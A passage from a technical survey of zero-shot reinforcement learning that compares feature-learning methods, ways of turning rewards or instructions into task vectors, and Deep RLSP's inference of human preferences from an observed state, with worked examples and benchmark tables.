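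METRA, the skill-learning method described earlier, also bases its features on travel time, but it learns features and policies together while exploring. HILP learns the features first, so it can train on stored data.

Distances in ordinary space can't always match travel times exactly. Suppose four states form a ring, with one step between neighbors and no discounting. State 1 is one step from state 0 and one step from state 2, which are two steps apart, so its features must lie exactly halfway between theirs. The same is true of state 3, so states 1 and 3 have identical features even though they are two steps apart. Distances are also symmetric, whereas a robot falls over much faster than it gets up. HILP's features are therefore an approximation in most environments, and later tests have given conflicting results on how well they work.

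### Regularized latent prediction

Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction (RLDP), the method of Jajoo and colleagues, uses latent next-state prediction, one of the least reliable objectives in the 2022 comparison. They found that with prediction alone, the features of randomly chosen states kept growing more similar during training, although they did not collapse completely.

This limits the tasks an agent can carry out. Suppose the features of a state at position x are (1, 0.01x). A reward equal to x is still in their span, but it needs a weight of 100 on the second feature, which multiplies any error in that feature by 100. As the features of different states become more alike, the differences that tasks depend on become smaller than the network's errors.

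RLDP adds the orthonormality penalty that Laplacian features and FB already use. Starting from h₀ = φ(s₀), the network g predicts several steps ahead by feeding its own output back in, so that h_{t+1} = g(h_t, a_t). The loss is

E[ Σ ‖h_t − φ̄(s_t)‖² ] + λ‖E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ] − I‖²

where the sum runs over one to five future steps, depending on the experiment, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. RLDP also scales every feature vector to the same length. Even with λ = 0.01, the features stayed distinct and returns improved significantly over λ = 0. The number of steps made little difference.

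Jajoo and colleagues also proved that a small loss leads to a good policy if the reward and the learned action values are linear in the features and the data covers the relevant behavior. The bound on lost return contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², so a useful guarantee can require a very small loss. With γ = 0.98, rewards of at most 1 and a coverage mismatch of 1, guaranteeing a shortfall of no more than a tenth of the best possible return requires a loss of about 0.000004.

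On ExORL's RND data, RLDP averaged 586 and FB 576 over 16 tasks when both had 512 features. When each method used its best number of features, RLDP averaged 629, FB 544, Laplacian features 389 and HILP 285. Each method had only four training runs, and FB's score for the walker's flip was 977 in one comparison and 206 in the other, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

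RLDP's average of 671 in the maze is more informative, because it shows that adding an orthonormality term to the encoders can work. Touati and colleagues had considered this in 2022 but doubted that it would be enough, because a network could keep x and y and fill the remaining features with irrelevant information.

Jajoo and colleagues then ran tests on D4RL, whose recordings come from partly trained or expert agents and cover few behaviors. FB's loss requires the value of the action its own policy would take next, and that action may not appear in such data, while latent prediction uses only recorded actions. Across six datasets with ten runs each, RLDP averaged 74, HILP 64 and FB 49, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. The paper reports a significant advantage for RLDP over FB on all six, but that can't be right for one of the hopper datasets, where the scores were 44.9 and 43.8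 with standard deviations of 13 and 7.

An ablation with four runs per variant separated the parts of the loss:

| Objective | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthonormality only | 51 | 56 | 95 |
| Prediction only | 49 | 55 | 98 |
| Both (RLDP) | 89 | 76 | 101 |
| Both, plus FB's loss | 89 | 49 | 27 |

The half-cheetah results give the clearest support for combining the two terms. Adding FB's loss did not reduce performance there, but it did on the other two robots. On the walker, orthonormality alone did nearly as well as the full method. Training in these tests also rewarded the policy for imitating the recorded actions, so good features may not have mattered much.

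The largest test used a simulated humanoid with a 358-dimensional state and 69-dimensional actions. Jajoo and colleagues learned features from stored data, froze them, and trained policies online for 45 tasks. RLDP was competitive with FB, HILP and proto successor measures, but no method was best on every task. Compared with a reference FB agent that had learned its features and policies together, RLDP scored higher at raising both arms to medium height (211 to 87) but much lower on one of the rotation tasks (14 to 218).

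### TD-JEPA: predicting features over the long run

RLDP predicts features a few steps ahead under recorded actions. Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, predict their discounted sum under each of the agent's own policies. In the simplest version, a predictor T takes the current features, an action and a task vector, and the loss is

E‖T(φ(s), a, z) − φ̄(s′) − γT̄(φ̄(s′), a′, z)‖²

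where a′ is the action that π_z picks in s′. This is the Bellman equation for successor features, so T learns ψ. The difference from earlier methods is that T receives φ(s) instead of the raw state, so the same loss also trains φ. The features must contain enough information to predict their own future.

The full method has separate encoders for control and for specifying tasks. For example, a robot needs its joint positions and speeds to walk through a building, but its task may depend only on which room it is in. One predictor uses the control encoder's output to predict future task features, and another predicts in the opposite direction. The task encoder supplies φ, and the agent finds z by least squares as usual. A version with a single shared encoder did fairly well, but separate encoders were better more often than not.

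Features that are zero everywhere would minimize this loss. Bagatella and colleagues proved that an idealized version with linear predictors never reaches that solution from a good starting point. If the predictor is always the best one for the current features, its errors are uncorrelated with those features. Each update moves the features only in the direction of these errors, so the features' sizes and correlations stay the same. The practical algorithm still includes the orthonormality penalty.

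A further theorem connects latent prediction with FB. If the features are orthonormal, all states are equally common, and every transition is as likely as its reverse, the latent-prediction loss changes the features in the same direction as a loss that directly factorizes the successor measure. Latent prediction therefore trains the features to capture the same long-run structure as FB. Robots with momentum violate the last condition, which Bagatella and colleagues name as a limitation.

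They tested 65 tasks on 13 datasets, four from ExORL and nine from OGBench, which has robots navigating mazes and moving objects. Agents received either joint and position data or camera images. ExORL scores are returns out of 1,000, and OGBench scores are success rates in percent:

| Features | ExORL, joint data | ExORL, images | OGBench, joint data | OGBench, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 591 | 293 | 15 | 31 |
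| HILP | 620 | 391 | 38 | 33 |
| FB | 648 | 456 | 39 | 40 |
| RLDP (earlier version) | 610 | 526 | 27 | 39 |
| One-step latent prediction | 619 | 514 | 26 | 40 |
| Multi-step latent prediction | 645 | 582 | 30 | 42 |
| TD-JEPA | 661 | 629 | 38 | 41 |

The last three rows show how the score depends on what the features predict. One-step prediction predicts the next state under the policy that gathered the data, multi-step prediction predicts future states over the long run under that policy, and TD-JEPA does so under the agent's own policies. Each extension raised the score in three of the four columns. The extensions made almost no difference with OGBench images, perhaps because that data already resembles expert behavior.

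HILP's average on OGBench combines very different results across tasks. With joint data, HILP succeeded 74% of the time at moving a single cube and FB 50%, while with two cubes HILP succeeded 20% of the time and FB 3%. In a maze where the data came from aimless exploration, HILP succeeded 2% of the time and FB 52%.

### Does the 2022 ranking still hold?

FB has continued to beat Laplacian features, scoring higher in all four of Bagatella and colleagues' groups and on average in Jajoo and colleagues' ExORL test. But FB is no longer the clear winner, though it remains close to the best methods with joint data. With ExORL images, TD-JEPA scored 38% higher than FB, and even one-step latent prediction did better. The 2022 comparison included no images.

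Latent prediction ranked low in the 2022 comparison but did much better in a later test. On RND data, it averaged 245 across the four environments in 2022, whereas Bagatella and colleagues got 619 from a one-step version. They tuned each method separately and gave all of them an explicit state encoder, which on average helped the older methods too. The low 2022 score was probably due in part to the implementation rather than the objective.

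Differences between research teams are in fact often larger than differences between methods. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, also tested several of them on ExORL data. The four teams used the same four environments with joint data, though their tasks differed slightly:

| Features | Touati and colleagues | Bagatella and colleagues | Jajoo and colleagues | Asadulaev and colleagues |
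|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 517 | 591 | 389 | – |
| HILP | – | 620 | 285 | 539 |
| FB | 621 | 648 | 544 | 593 |
| RLDP | – | 610 | 629 | – |
| TD-JEPA | – | 661 | – | 553 |

HILP's highest score is more than twice its lowest. RLDP and TD-JEPA each came first in the paper that introduced it and behind FB in the other paper that tested it. FB is the only method that all four teams tested, and its scores vary the least among methods with more than two results.

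The evidence on narrow data also conflicts. RLDP did better than FB on D4RL, but the earlier version did much worse than FB on OGBench with joint data (27% to 39%). Both benchmarks' datasets have low coverage, but D4RL's recordings each come from agents practicing a single form of locomotion, while OGBench requires an agent to reach many different goals. A method may therefore need different properties to do well on each.

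The choice of task vector also limits how well these agents perform. Asadulaev and colleagues raised FB's average from 593 to 627 by searching for better task vectors, without changing its pre-trained networks. That 34-point gain is larger than TD-JEPA's 13-point lead over FB in Bagatella and colleagues' test with joint data.

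## Turning a reward into a task vector

A pre-trained agent may have a good policy for a task but fail to use it, because it must first find the right task vector. The usual method, least squares, is exact only for rewards in the span of the features. For any other reward, the closest fit can produce the wrong behavior.

### How a close fit goes wrong

Take the row of states A, B and C again, with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and a discount of 0.5. Suppose A and B each give a reward of 1 and C gives 0. This is outside the span, because C's reward isn't the sum of the other two. Least squares over the three states gives z = (1/3, 1/3):

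| State | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 |
| B | 1 | 1/3 |
| C | 0 | 2/3 |

The fitted reward ranks C, the worst state, highest. Under this reward, walking from A to C and staying there is worth 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, while staying in A is worth only 2/3. So the agent walks to C, passing through B once, and gets a true return of 1, whereas staying in A would have earned 2. The agent already had a policy that stays in A, for instance the one for z = (1, 0).

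Uneven data can make the problem worse, because least squares weights every stored state equally. Asadulaev and colleagues pre-trained a forward-backward (FB) agent on points in a donut-shaped area, with most of the data close to the hole. They gave it rewards in the shape of a square, a cross and two circles. The standard formula mostly fitted the crowded inner region and blurred the shapes. A different task vector for the same features reproduced the shapes much more sharply, so the features did not cause the blurring.

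More features don't necessarily help either. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of features in HILP, the method whose features measure travel time, while keeping the number of reward samples fixed. Using the task vector found by least squares, a simulated ant in a maze reached the goal 74% of the time with 50 features, but only 9% of the time with 500.

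Some of the lost performance comes from imperfect pre-training rather than from the fit. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) searched for better task vectors while keeping the pre-trained policy network fixed. Even when they scored candidates by the fitted reward on stored data, the search improved on the original policy by about 10–15% for two of three feature types. If pre-training had worked perfectly, the original policy would already have been the best one for that reward. Scoring candidates by the true reward helped more.

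### Ranking states instead of matching rewards

The method of Tu and colleagues, BLS (for "beyond least squares"), starts from a bound on the return an agent loses by optimizing a fitted reward:

lost return ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ · ‖Δr‖_∞

The first factor is the total absolute difference, over all states, between the agent's discounted visits and the best policy's, from the starting point where that total is largest. The second factor is the largest error in any state's fitted reward. In the example, starting from A, the best policy makes two discounted visits to A, while the agent makes one to B and one to C, so the total difference is 4. The largest reward error is 2/3. The bound is therefore 4 × 2/3 = 8/3, compared with an actual loss of 1.

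The product is zero if either factor is zero, so an agent loses nothing as long as it visits the same states as the best policy, however wrong its fitted rewards are. Least squares reduces only the reward error, and it reduces the average error rather than the largest. Nobody knows which states the best policy visits before finding it, so BLS instead aims to rank high-reward states above low-reward ones. Tu and colleagues say that similar rankings tend to lead to similar visits, but they present this as an empirical observation, not a theorem.

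BLS divides the sampled states into a high-reward set G and a low-reward set N, and starts from the least-squares solution z_LS. It then adjusts z by gradient descent to reduce

log Σ_G exp(−φ(s)·z) + log Σ_N exp(φ(s)·z) + λ E[ (φ(s)·z − φ(s)·z_LS)² ]

The first two terms are the soft-margin loss. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth approximation of the maximum, so the lowest fitted rewards in G dominate the first term and the highest in N dominate the second. Lowering this loss pushes these two groups of rewards apart. The last term, the trust-region loss, keeps the fitted rewards close to those from least squares, and λ sets its weight.

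In the example, G contains A and B, and N contains C. The loss treats the two features alike, so the best z has the form (t, t), with fitted rewards t, t and 2t. The soft-margin loss is then

log(2e^(−t)) + log(e^(2t)) = log 2 + t

The fitted rewards differ from the least-squares ones by t − 1/3 in A and B and by twice that in C. The average of the three squares is 2(t − 1/3)², and the total loss is

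log 2 + t + 2λ(t − 1/3)²

Its slope, 1 + 4λ(t − 1/3), is zero at t = 1/3 − 1/(4λ). C ranks last only if t is negative, which requires λ < 0.75. With λ = 0.5, t is −1/6, and the fitted rewards are −1/6, −1/6 and −1/3. The agent now avoids C and earns the full return of 2.

This calculation omits the step that rescales z to length 1 after every update. Because A and B are exactly symmetric in this example, each update would move z straight toward zero and the rescaling would push it back out, so t would never become negative. The example shows why the loss favors the right ranking, but not that the full algorithm always finds it.

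### Where BLS helped and where it didn't

On OGBench's maze and object-moving tasks, G consisted of the states with the highest possible reward. These are the average success rates in percent, over three runs. (ICVF is a method that learns features from recordings of states alone.)

| Features | Joint data, least squares | Joint data, BLS | Images, least squares | Images, BLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
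| Laplacian | 13.0 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 30.3 |
| ICVF | 25.8 | 28.3 | 23.2 | 23.3 |
| HILP | 31.1 | 39.1 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
| FB | 40.8 | 44.8 | 37.5 | 39.1 |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6 | 45.3 | 35.7 | 39.8 |

With joint data, BLS raised TD-JEPA's success rate at moving a single cube from 20% to 56%. It lowered ICVF's success rate on the same task from 20% to 13%, and FB's from 52% to 46% in a large maze where the agent had to piece together a route from short recordings. With HILP features, BLS did about as well as an agent that trained only on reaching goals and received the goal directly (39.1% versus 37.7%).

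Tu and colleagues also tested 20 DeepMind Control tasks, most of which give some reward in many states. They put the top 5% of sampled rewards in G and kept the new task vector close to the old one. Averaged over four feature types, BLS raised the return on 18 of the 20 tasks, and the average return rose from 563 to 619. The return fell by less than four points on the other two tasks, standing and running with the walker.

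The results behind these averages varied by task. With FB features alone, BLS did worse than least squares on 10 of the 20 tasks, mostly by small margins. Nearly three-quarters of the total gain came from the eight tasks in which a point moves through a maze.

The humanoid tests used FB-CPR, a version of FB that also learns from recordings of human motion. BLS improved performance on 42 of 45 tasks and raised the average return across five pre-trained models from 0.50 to 0.65 of an expert's. However, a much simpler rule, which uses the average features of the best-rewarded states as the task vector, reached 0.61. Much of the lost return on these tasks therefore seems to come from giving ordinary states as much weight as good ones. BLS still improved on better starting points. A version of the formula that gives extra weight to high rewards reached 0.61 alone and 0.70 with BLS.

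The adjustment takes at most 1.4 seconds on one graphics card, but it requires choosing λ. A small λ worked best for tasks that reward only a few states, and a large λ worked best for tasks with frequent rewards. On OGBench, Tu and colleagues used values from 0.3 to 20, depending on the features and the type of input. Least squares has no such setting, so tuning λ may account for part of the difference.

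### Correcting for what the data contains

Asadulaev and colleagues' method, Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning (ZOL), addresses uneven data by estimating how often a policy would visit each stored state. FB already contains this information. Let W_z be the average of F over the states where episodes begin, with actions from the policy π_z. The share of time that π_z spends near a state, divided by that state's share of the buffer, is then approximately

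w_z(s) = (1 − γ) W_z·B(s)

In the two-room example from the section on FB, an agent that always steps right has F = (0, 4), and the discount is 0.5. The formula gives 2 for the right room and 0 for the left. This is correct because the agent spends all its time in a room that makes up half the buffer. If the right room gives a reward of 3, the weighted average over the buffer is ½·2·3 = 3, which is what the agent receives per step. ZOL changes z by gradient ascent to raise this estimate, with penalties for extreme ratios and for moving far from the original task vector.

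As written, the formula gives an estimate that depends on the reward only through the averages of r(s)B(s) and r(s), and the first of these is FB's own task vector. The search could therefore find a policy that pre-training had matched to the wrong z, but it could not recover any part of the reward that the features don't capture. In practice, ZOL also passes the ratios through a function that keeps them positive, so its estimate uses more of the reward than these two averages.

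Besides its gains on ExORL's exploratory data, ZOL raised FB's average success on eight OGBench datasets from 45% to 47% in Asadulaev and colleagues' own test. When Tu and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine datasets, ZOL averaged 40.2%, the standard formula 40.8% and BLS 44.8%. ZOL's effect again varied widely between datasets. It raised success from 8% to 34% on a task with several kinds of objects but lowered it from 70% to 52% in one of the mazes.

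### Improving the task vector by acting

If the agent can try out the task, it can correct its task vector z using real returns. Sikchi and colleagues developed two ways to do this, ReLA and LoLA. Both start from the least-squares solution and change only z, which has at most a few hundred numbers, while the policy network has millions of weights.

ReLA (Residual Latent Adaptation) splits the action value into a part the agent already knows and a part it has to learn:

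Q for the true reward = ψ(s, a, z)·z_LS + Q for the leftover reward r − φ·z_LS

In the A-B-C example, the leftover rewards are 2/3, 2/3 and −2/3. For staying in A, the known part is 2/3 and the leftover part is 4/3, which add up to the true value of 2. For walking to C, the known part is 1 and the leftover part is 0, which add up to 1. An agent that has learned the leftover part therefore prefers to stay. ReLA trains a small network to predict the leftover part from the agent's experience, then moves z toward policies with a higher total.

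LoLA (Lookahead Latent Adaptation) adjusts the task vector z without training a second network. It draws several vectors near z and runs each one's policy from the same state for 100 or 250 steps. It scores each run by adding the reward collected to the pre-trained estimate of the reward after the last step, then shifts z toward the vectors that scored above the average of the others. LoLA must reset the environment to start every run from the same state, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a physical robot.

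Sikchi and colleagues tested 64 tasks, including the 45 humanoid ones, with five runs each. After 20 episodes, LoLA improved returns by about 10% on the simpler control tasks and 40% on the humanoid. ReLA made comparable gains on the control tasks by the end, but its returns in the point maze dropped at first. Fine-tuning the whole policy network caused much larger drops, and the humanoid lost its skills within a few steps and did not recover them quickly.

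These gains did not carry over to OGBench. Tu and colleagues gave both methods 20 episodes per task and averaged the results over five feature types. Least squares succeeded 28.7% of the time, LoLA 27.7% and ReLA 20.8%, while BLS reached 35.1% without acting. This is probably because most OGBench episodes that miss the goal give little information about how to reach it. BLS had an advantage because its sample of labeled states showed what the goal looked like.

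### When the reward appears only through action

Such a sample isn't always available. If the reward comes from a user's reactions or from electricity prices, the agent can't compute it for stored states and has to discover it by acting.

*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella et al., 2025) treats this as a linear bandit problem. In a linear bandit, a player repeatedly chooses among options, each described by a list of numbers. The payoff is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise, and the player doesn't know the weights. Here each option is a policy, the list is its successor features, and the unknown weights are the task vector.

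Their method, OpTI-BFM, keeps a running least-squares estimate ẑ and a matrix that records which features the agent has seen:

V = cI + Σ φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ, summed over the states visited so far

Here c is a small positive constant, and the inverse, V⁻¹, is the uncertainty matrix. If each feature is 1 inside one region of a map and 0 elsewhere, the diagonal of V contains each region's visit count plus c, and the diagonal of V⁻¹ contains one divided by each of those values. With c = 1, 99 visits to a kitchen and 3 to a garage give entries of 1/100 and 1/4. For general features, V⁻¹ measures uncertainty about combinations of features in the same way, so seeing one combination many times also reduces uncertainty about similar ones.

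The agent picks the z that maximizes

ψ(s, z)·ẑ + β √( ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z) )

The first term is the return the agent expects from π_z, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty. A policy that would make ten discounted visits to the kitchen has an uncertainty of 10·√(1/100) = 1, while one that would make ten visits to the garage has 10·√(1/4) = 5. If the expected returns are equal, the agent goes to the garage. It finds a high reward or learns that there is none, and the bonus shrinks in both cases.

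Rupf and colleagues proved that the total return lost over n episodes grows roughly as d√n, where d is the number of features, so the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes perfect successor features, a reward in their span apart from noise, and an exact solution to the maximization. The proof covers only a version that keeps z fixed during each episode. The version they used in practice picks a new z at every step from 128 random candidates, and it learned faster.

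OpTI-BFM was tested with FB features on 12 tasks for the simulated walker, cheetah and four-legged robot, with three training runs. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, it matched an "oracle" that computed its task vector from 50,000 labeled states. LoLA made slower progress when it had to start from a random task vector without resets. OpTI-BFM could also follow a changing target speed once it gave older rewards less weight. The oracle uses ordinary least squares, and OpTI-BFM estimates the task vector the same way. OpTI-BFM needs fewer labels, but it cannot represent a reward like the one in the A-B-C example.

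*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, from June 2026, presents nearly the same rule, called USF-UCB. Its experiments are much smaller, using a grid of 81 cells with nine features, either regions or Laplacian eigenvectors. On ten random tasks, all with rewards in the span of the features plus noise, the agent settled on the best cells after roughly 100 to 150 steps. Labeling every cell once would have taken only 81 labels, so the test shows that the rule works but not that it reduces the labeling needed.

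In the exploration runs, measuring uncertainty in terms of region features led the agent to enter each region but gave it no incentive to explore the corners. This saves time if the reward is uniform within a region, but otherwise the agent can miss the best cell even when it is certain of its estimate.

### Encoding rewards with a trained network

All of these methods still describe a task as a weighted sum of fixed features. Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) dropped this restriction in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*. They trained one network to turn a handful of examples, each a state with its reward, into a code z, and a second network to predict the reward of a different state from that state and z. Because the two networks receive different states, z has to capture the reward function as a whole, not just the examples. A penalty limits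 how much information z can carry.

Training requires many reward functions, so the researchers generated random ones from the unlabeled data. A third were rewards for reaching a goal, a third were random weighted sums of the state's coordinates, and a third were the outputs of small random neural networks. After training the encoder, they froze it and trained a policy that takes the task vector z as input. For a new task, the encoder computes z from 32 examples without any fitting.

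The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100 with five runs per method, were:

| Tasks | Reward encoding | FB | Successor features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 53 | 26 | 12 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 66 | 3 | 1 |
| Walker, reaching goals | 94 | 58 | 100 |
| Cheetah, reaching goals | 58 | 1 | 0 |
| Walker, moving at a given speed | 34 | 64 | 38 |
| Cheetah, moving at a given speed | 20 | 51 | 25 |

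FB and successor features each used 5,120 reward examples. They also came from a different codebase and used a different algorithm to learn policies, so the encoder may not account for all of the large gaps.

The speed tasks show that a learned encoder is limited by the rewards it trained on, much as a weighted sum is limited by its features. Goals made up a third of the training rewards, and the agent did well on goals. Frans and colleagues call their choice of reward functions "somewhat ad hoc" and say it is unclear whether a general choice exists. A designer who knows what kind of task to expect can add suitable reward functions before training, but that puts some human knowledge back into pre-training.

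### From a sentence to a task vector

Most people would rather describe a task in words than label states with rewards. Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) introduced *RLZero*, which converts a written instruction into a task vector in three steps. First, a video model generates frames of the agent doing what the instruction describes. An image-matching model then finds the stored observation that looks most like each frame, comparing short runs of frames because a single image doesn't show speed. Finally, the agent computes a task vector that makes it imitate the matched states.

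The last step needs no training. Suppose the reward for a state is its share of the matched states divided by its share of the buffer. Multiplying this reward by the features and averaging over the buffer cancels the buffer's share, which leaves

z = average of φ(s) over the matched states

With FB, φ here is the backward map B. RLZero can specify a pose or a repeated movement, but an average doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so the vector for "sit down, then stand up" would be much the same as for the reverse, apart from differences in speed and direction of movement.

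RLZero needs no descriptions of the agent's own recordings, although its video and image models rely on networks trained on internet data. The researchers tried 25 instructions, such as "walk like a human" and "do lunges", across four simulated bodies, with five runs per instruction. They asked GPT-4o, a language model that can also examine images, whether each result fit the instruction better than a baseline policy's did. RLZero beat the baseline in 83.2% of comparisons and GenRL, an alternative method, in 76.8%. That is a difference of eight comparisons out of 125, and GPT-4o's judgments only partly agree with people's. The difference in speed is much clearer. RLZero took about 25 seconds per instruction, while GenRL took three to five hours because it trains a new policy for each one.

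The same method works from existing videos, including clips of people and a cat doing a handstand. Some failures are easy to diagnose from the intermediate images. Sometimes the video model failed to generate what the instruction described. In other cases, the image matcher responded to the background or confused the walker's head with its legs, which look almost the same.

Sikchi and colleagues also tried skipping the video and training a small network to map the instruction's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, directly to z. On the walker, this lowered the win rate from 91% to 66%. *Text-to-3D Policy* (2026) reports a related problem, that general-purpose language embeddings contain too little information about behavior to specify a task. Its solution is to learn a code for behavior first. One network turns a short stretch of a demonstration, including the rewards,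 into a code, and a second network predicts rewards from that code. The system then learns to match instructions to the codes. This resembles the reward encoder of Frans and colleagues, but it needs demonstrations with rewards for many tasks, which RLZero was designed to do without.

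## Deep RLSP: inferring a reward from one observed state

Reward samples and written instructions both require someone to state the task. People leave things out, especially about what is already as they want it. Someone who sends a robot to the door rarely adds that it shouldn't knock over the vase on the way. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, pointed out that the robot can infer some of these unstated preferences from the room. People have been acting there for a long time, so its current state reflects what they want.

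### What an unbroken vase reveals

Suppose Alice lives in the room and has crossed it five times. Each time she could walk straight through the vase or go around it. If she didn't care and picked a route at random, the probability that the vase survived would be (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If she cared enough to go around it 99% of the time, the probability would be 95%. An intact vase is therefore about 30 times as likely if Alice cares about it. But the carpet looks the same whether or not she likes walking on it, so the robot can't learn that preference from the carpet's condition.

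Shah and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features, φ(s)·z, and that she acted for T steps before the robot arrived. She usually picks an action that is much better than the others, but chooses almost at random between actions of similar value. For any z, the probability of the observed state s₀ is then

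p(s₀ | z) = Σ p(past, s₀ | z), summed over all pasts that end in s₀

RLSP looks for weights that make this probability high. It starts from a guess and repeatedly moves z in the direction that raises log p(s₀ | z) fastest. In a deterministic environment, this direction is

E[ total features over pasts that end in s₀ ] − E[ total features when acting on the current z ]

Both averages cover T steps and use the same starting points. With two crossings and a single feature that is 1 if the vase is broken and 0 otherwise, the feature adds up to 0 in every past that ends with an intact vase. At a weight of 0, the simulated Alice is indifferent, so the vase is broken with probability 1/2 after one crossing and 3/4 after two, a total of 1.25. The difference is −1.25, so the weight falls. At a weight of −2, she usually goes around the vase and the difference is only −0.18. The difference never reaches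 zero, because a stronger penalty always makes an intact vase slightly more likely. Shah and colleagues therefore added a prior that favors small weights.

### Results in small grid worlds

In the first tests, the robot received an incomplete reward, such as one only for reaching a purple door, and added the reward it had inferred from s₀. Shah and colleagues compared this with three alternatives: using the given reward alone, penalizing any change in the features, and relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for making other states harder to reach.

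| Task | Given reward only | Penalty for changes | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare a vase on the way to a door | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spare a moving toy train as well | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harvest apples, with no reward given | No | No | No | Yes |
| Keep the train powered, as the given reward asks | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Keep the train powered, though the given reward omits this | No | No | No | Yes |
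| Spare a vase far from Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The apple and battery tasks show what RLSP adds to a general rule against changing things. The robot saw two apples in a basket that had been empty, and inferred that Alice wanted apples there. In the train's room, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running, so the robot inferred that using up batteries was acceptable, whereas the two penalties treat it as damage.

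RLSP broke the last vase. Alice would never have passed it, so the fact that it was intact was not evidence of what she wanted. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered every possible starting point. Some of the routes from those points passed the vase, so the robot left it intact.

The inferred reward also depends on the assumed T. If T is too short, almost any goal could explain Alice's few actions. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid but no longer learns to collect apples, because someone who valued them highly would have collected more than two in 100 steps.

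All of this relied on hand-coded features (such as the number of broken vases), complete knowledge of the dynamics, and environments small enough for the algorithm to account for every possible past.

### Learned features and simulated pasts

Deep RLSP, the 2021 method of Lindner and colleagues, replaces the hand-coded features with learned ones and samples likely pasts instead of summing over all of them. The features come from a variational autoencoder, which differs from a plain autoencoder by adding noise to its codes and keeping them close to a standard bell curve. This encourages similar codes to represent similar states. The autoencoder is usually trained on recordings of an agent acting at random, which contain no human input.

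The robot can't learn these features from the observed state alone. A network trained on one state can reconstruct it perfectly while ignoring its input, and then it gives every state the same features. The two averages in the update would be equal for any z, so the weights would never change. The robot can't learn the dynamics from one state either, since seeing an intact vase doesn't show that a broken one stays broken. It needs exploration data to learn how states can differ and which states lead to which. The observed state then indicates which of those possibilities someone preferred.

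To simulate the past, Deep RLSP alternates between two networks. The inverse policy takes a state and predicts the action that led to it. The inverse dynamics model takes that state and action and predicts the previous state. (This model is different from the one of the same name in the eleven-method comparison.) Starting from s₀, Deep RLSP can repeat this for as many steps back as needed.

In each update, the agent first simulates backward from s₀ to estimate what happened before it. The agent then runs its current policy forward in the simulator. The weights z move toward the features of the backward trajectories and away from those of the forward ones. The agent retrains its policy on the new reward, then retrains the inverse policy on the new policy's behavior. The weights stop changing once the backward and forward trajectories have the same features.

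This is circular because the imagined past depends on a policy that is still a guess. If that policy never gets near s₀, the inverse policy has no relevant examples and has to extrapolate. The method also takes far more work than zero-shot transfer, since the agent has to keep retraining its policy as the weights change.

### Running, balancing and jumping

Lindner and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. They trained a policy on a task's true reward, sampled one or more states from its behavior, and gave Deep RLSP only those states. The cheetah and the one-legged hopper both learned to move forward, though not as well as policies trained on the true reward. For comparison, an earlier method needed 750 human judgments of video clips to make a cheetah run.

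The states in these tests include speeds as well as joint positions, so a single state of a running cheetah shows which way it is going. AverageFeatures, a much simpler baseline, uses this information without simulating the past. It sets the weights to the average features of the observed states. With one observed state this is z = φ(s₀), the same formula that sent the agent to a goal on the ring. From one state of a cheetah running backward, AverageFeatures earned a return of 12,443 and Deep RLSP earned 5,730, so simulating the past reduced the return from the same features by more than half on this task.

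AverageFeatures failed on the other kind of task, balancing a pendulum, possibly because the feature to avoid, tilt, is 0 when the pendulum is balanced. If the size of the tilt were the only feature, AverageFeatures would set its weight to 0 and give every state the same reward. Deep RLSP would find more tilt in its forward simulations than in its backward ones and give tilt a negative weight. The same reasoning applies to the number of broken vases, which is also 0 in the state people want. The features present in s₀ are enough to infer that a person wanted more of them, but inferring that the person wanted to avoid something requires comparing s₀ with what would otherwise have happened.

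Another test used two skills for which nobody had written a reward. The skill-discovery method DADS produced a cheetah that balances on its front leg and one that jumps. From a single state, Deep RLSP learned roughly how to balance, but the cheetah balanced poorly and its head sometimes touched the ground. The researchers judged both skills by watching videos, which is weaker evidence than the returns on the running tasks.

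### What the learned features missed

Lindner and colleagues also repeated the grid-world tests with learned models of the past, but they kept the hand-coded features. The tasks depended on door locations, and self-supervised learning could not identify these as important because nothing in unlabeled transitions sets the cell with the purple door apart from other cells. An autoencoder keeps whatever helps to reconstruct the state, and a small object that rarely changes helps little. If the features leave out the vase, no set of weights can protect it, even when the state of the room clearly shows that Alice cares about it.

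Under random actions the pendulum falls almost immediately, so the training data contained no balanced states and the networks couldn't simulate a past that led to one. The researchers had to train them on data from an expert policy. This weakens the result as a test of learning from one state, because the expert data already shows how to balance. Shah and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that unsupervised exploration or skill learning might help an agent reach such states by itself.

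In a 2021 article about the method, Lindner and Shah wrote that such simple feature learning was unlikely to work in much larger environments or on real robots. They expected better world models to help.

### From Alice's reward to the robot's behavior

Even a perfectly inferred reward is Alice's, and the robot may need to do something else. In the simulated tests, the "human" and the robot had the same body, so the policy used to explain the past could also control the robot. A household robot with wheels couldn't use a human's policy this way.

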